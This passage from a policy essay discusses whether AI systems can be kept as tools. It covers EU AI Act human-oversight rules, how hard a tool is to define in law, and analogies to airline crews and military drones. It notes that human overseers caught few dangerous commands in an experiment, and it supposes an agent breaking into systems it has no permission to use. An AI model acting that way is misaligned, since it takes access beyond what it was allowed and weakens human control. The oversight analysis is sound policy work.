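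Amodei and thezvi both doubt that liability would be enough on its own. Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and a company can't lose more than it owns. If an accident costs $10 trillion and the company is worth $1 trillion, the company faces having to pay for at most a tenth of the damage.

Countries can face the same dilemma as companies. In BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*, Bengio recommends AI without goals of its own. But he warns that Canadian companies will probably lose out if the United States and China have the most powerful systems and Canada does not. He would eventually use non-agentic AI to help build safe agents, so even he does not propose keeping every system a tool forever. Amodei rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution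 than Amodei's plan includes.

### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk systems include many that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or mark exams.

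The duty was to apply to such uses from August 2026. An amending law postponed it to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Companies can still sell high-risk systems in Europe without meeting this duty.

Article 14 mostly does not require a person to approve each decision a system makes. A bank could let an agent process loan applications if a trained employee could follow its work, reverse a decision and switch it off. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

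A developer that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenues of €10 billion, that is €300 million. But companies are fined for poor oversight rather than for autonomy, so they have a reason to supervise their agents but little reason to go back to tools. A general coding agent usually falls outside the high-risk list.

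The law also can't make people pay attention. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, even though their interface let them refuse every one. To find out whether oversight works, a regulator would have to test the overseers, for example by planting faulty decisions and counting how many they catch.

### Whether a law can define a tool

A stricter law would have to define a tool, which is hard because the same model can power a chatbot and an agent. A law about models would miss the scaffold that turns a model into an agent. A law about products would be hard to enforce against customers who write their own scaffold or have the weights. Branwen argues that no hard boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, which would make a tool even harder to define, since even a list of search results changes what people do.

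If a law defined a tool as a system that takes no outside action without a person's approval, a company could comply by asking the user to approve a script of 1,000 commands with one click. If the law required a click for each command, many users would soon approve them without reading. Either way, the product could meet the definition without anyone checking the commands.

One reply is that laws often set cutoffs for things that vary by degree. Officials can set and adjust a speed limit without a theory of dangerous driving. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* sorted 30 products by the user's role, which suggests that an outsider can often tell roughly how autonomous a product is. But many of those products spanned several levels of autonomy, and their developers had no legal reason to disguise how autonomous they were.

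Under Aguirre's approach, a company that wanted lighter treatment would have to show that its system was weak in autonomy, generality or intelligence, so regulators would not have to prove that it was an agent. This is more practical for a narrow product, whose limits are easy to demonstrate, than for a general model that becomes an agent when a customer adds a few lines of code.

A law could also restrict particular actions without using the word "tool". It might require a named person to authorise any payment above €10,000, any deletion of medical records or any change to a power station's controls, whatever software proposed it. Inspectors could check the records of those actions without deciding whether the software had goals. Such a law would leave a few dangerous decisions to people, but it would allow agents to do almost everything else, so it would not keep systems as tools in general.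 It would also offer little protection against an agent that breaks into systems it has no permission to use.

### Airline crews

Commercial aviation has the best example of a rule that has kept people in charge of highly automated machines. American regulations require at least two pilots on airline flights, even though the autopilot does most of the flying. Manufacturers and airlines have shown interest in leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency studied the idea and concluded in 2025 that current cockpits could not be shown to be as safe with one pilot as with two.

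The two-pilot rule has lasted partly because it binds competing airlines alike. In the two-firm game, neither airline can get the payoff of 14 by removing a pilot while its rival keeps two. The rule is also easy to check, since an inspector can count the people in a cockpit, and cheap to follow. If a second pilot costs $250 an hour, a three-hour flight with 150 passengers costs $5 more per passenger, and the aircraft arrives no later.

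Even so, aviation has kept pilots more as supervisors than as users of tools. They don't approve each movement of the controls, so an aircraft on autopilot is an agent for long stretches. Large airliners also once carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, but automation had replaced all three on new aircraft by the late 1980s. Regulators have kept the remaining pilots despite Branwen's doubts about them.

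### Military drones

Branwen expected the opposite outcome for military drones. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that the Pentagon will slide "inevitably" towards fully autonomous drone warfare, despite its assurances that a person would always stay in the decision loop. He wrote that the US Air Force could not hire and keep enough drone pilots, that operational pressure was leading the remaining ones to approve decisions without real scrutiny, and that the Pentagon wanted to stay ahead of Russia and China.

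The written policy was always looser than those assurances. Since 2012, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a 2023 revision kept the phrase. Senior officials must also approve some weapons before development and again before use in the field. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. In 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years.

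The war in Ukraine has moved military practice in the direction Branwen predicted. By 2024, some drones could follow a target their pilot had chosen and steer themselves through the last part of the attack. The main reason was jamming, which isn't part of Branwen's economic argument. An enemy can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that needs its pilot's approval at that moment will fail. An army therefore has a reason to remove the pilot even if the pilot is fast, cheap and skilled.

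His prediction is right about the direction but not yet fully established. In the Ukrainian example, a person still selects the target, and software takes over only the final approach. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons programmed to attack without a connection to an operator, but did not confirm that any had killed someone on its own. Armies keep such details secret, so outsiders may not learn when a person stops choosing the targets.

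The difference between the two fields suggests where oversight rules might hold for AI. A lender's system resembles an airliner because the lender's competitors in the same country face the same regulator, and a customer can usually wait an hour for a human decision. An agent that defends a network against an automated attack is closer to a drone because the attacker obeys no rules, and the defender could lose the whole network by waiting an hour.
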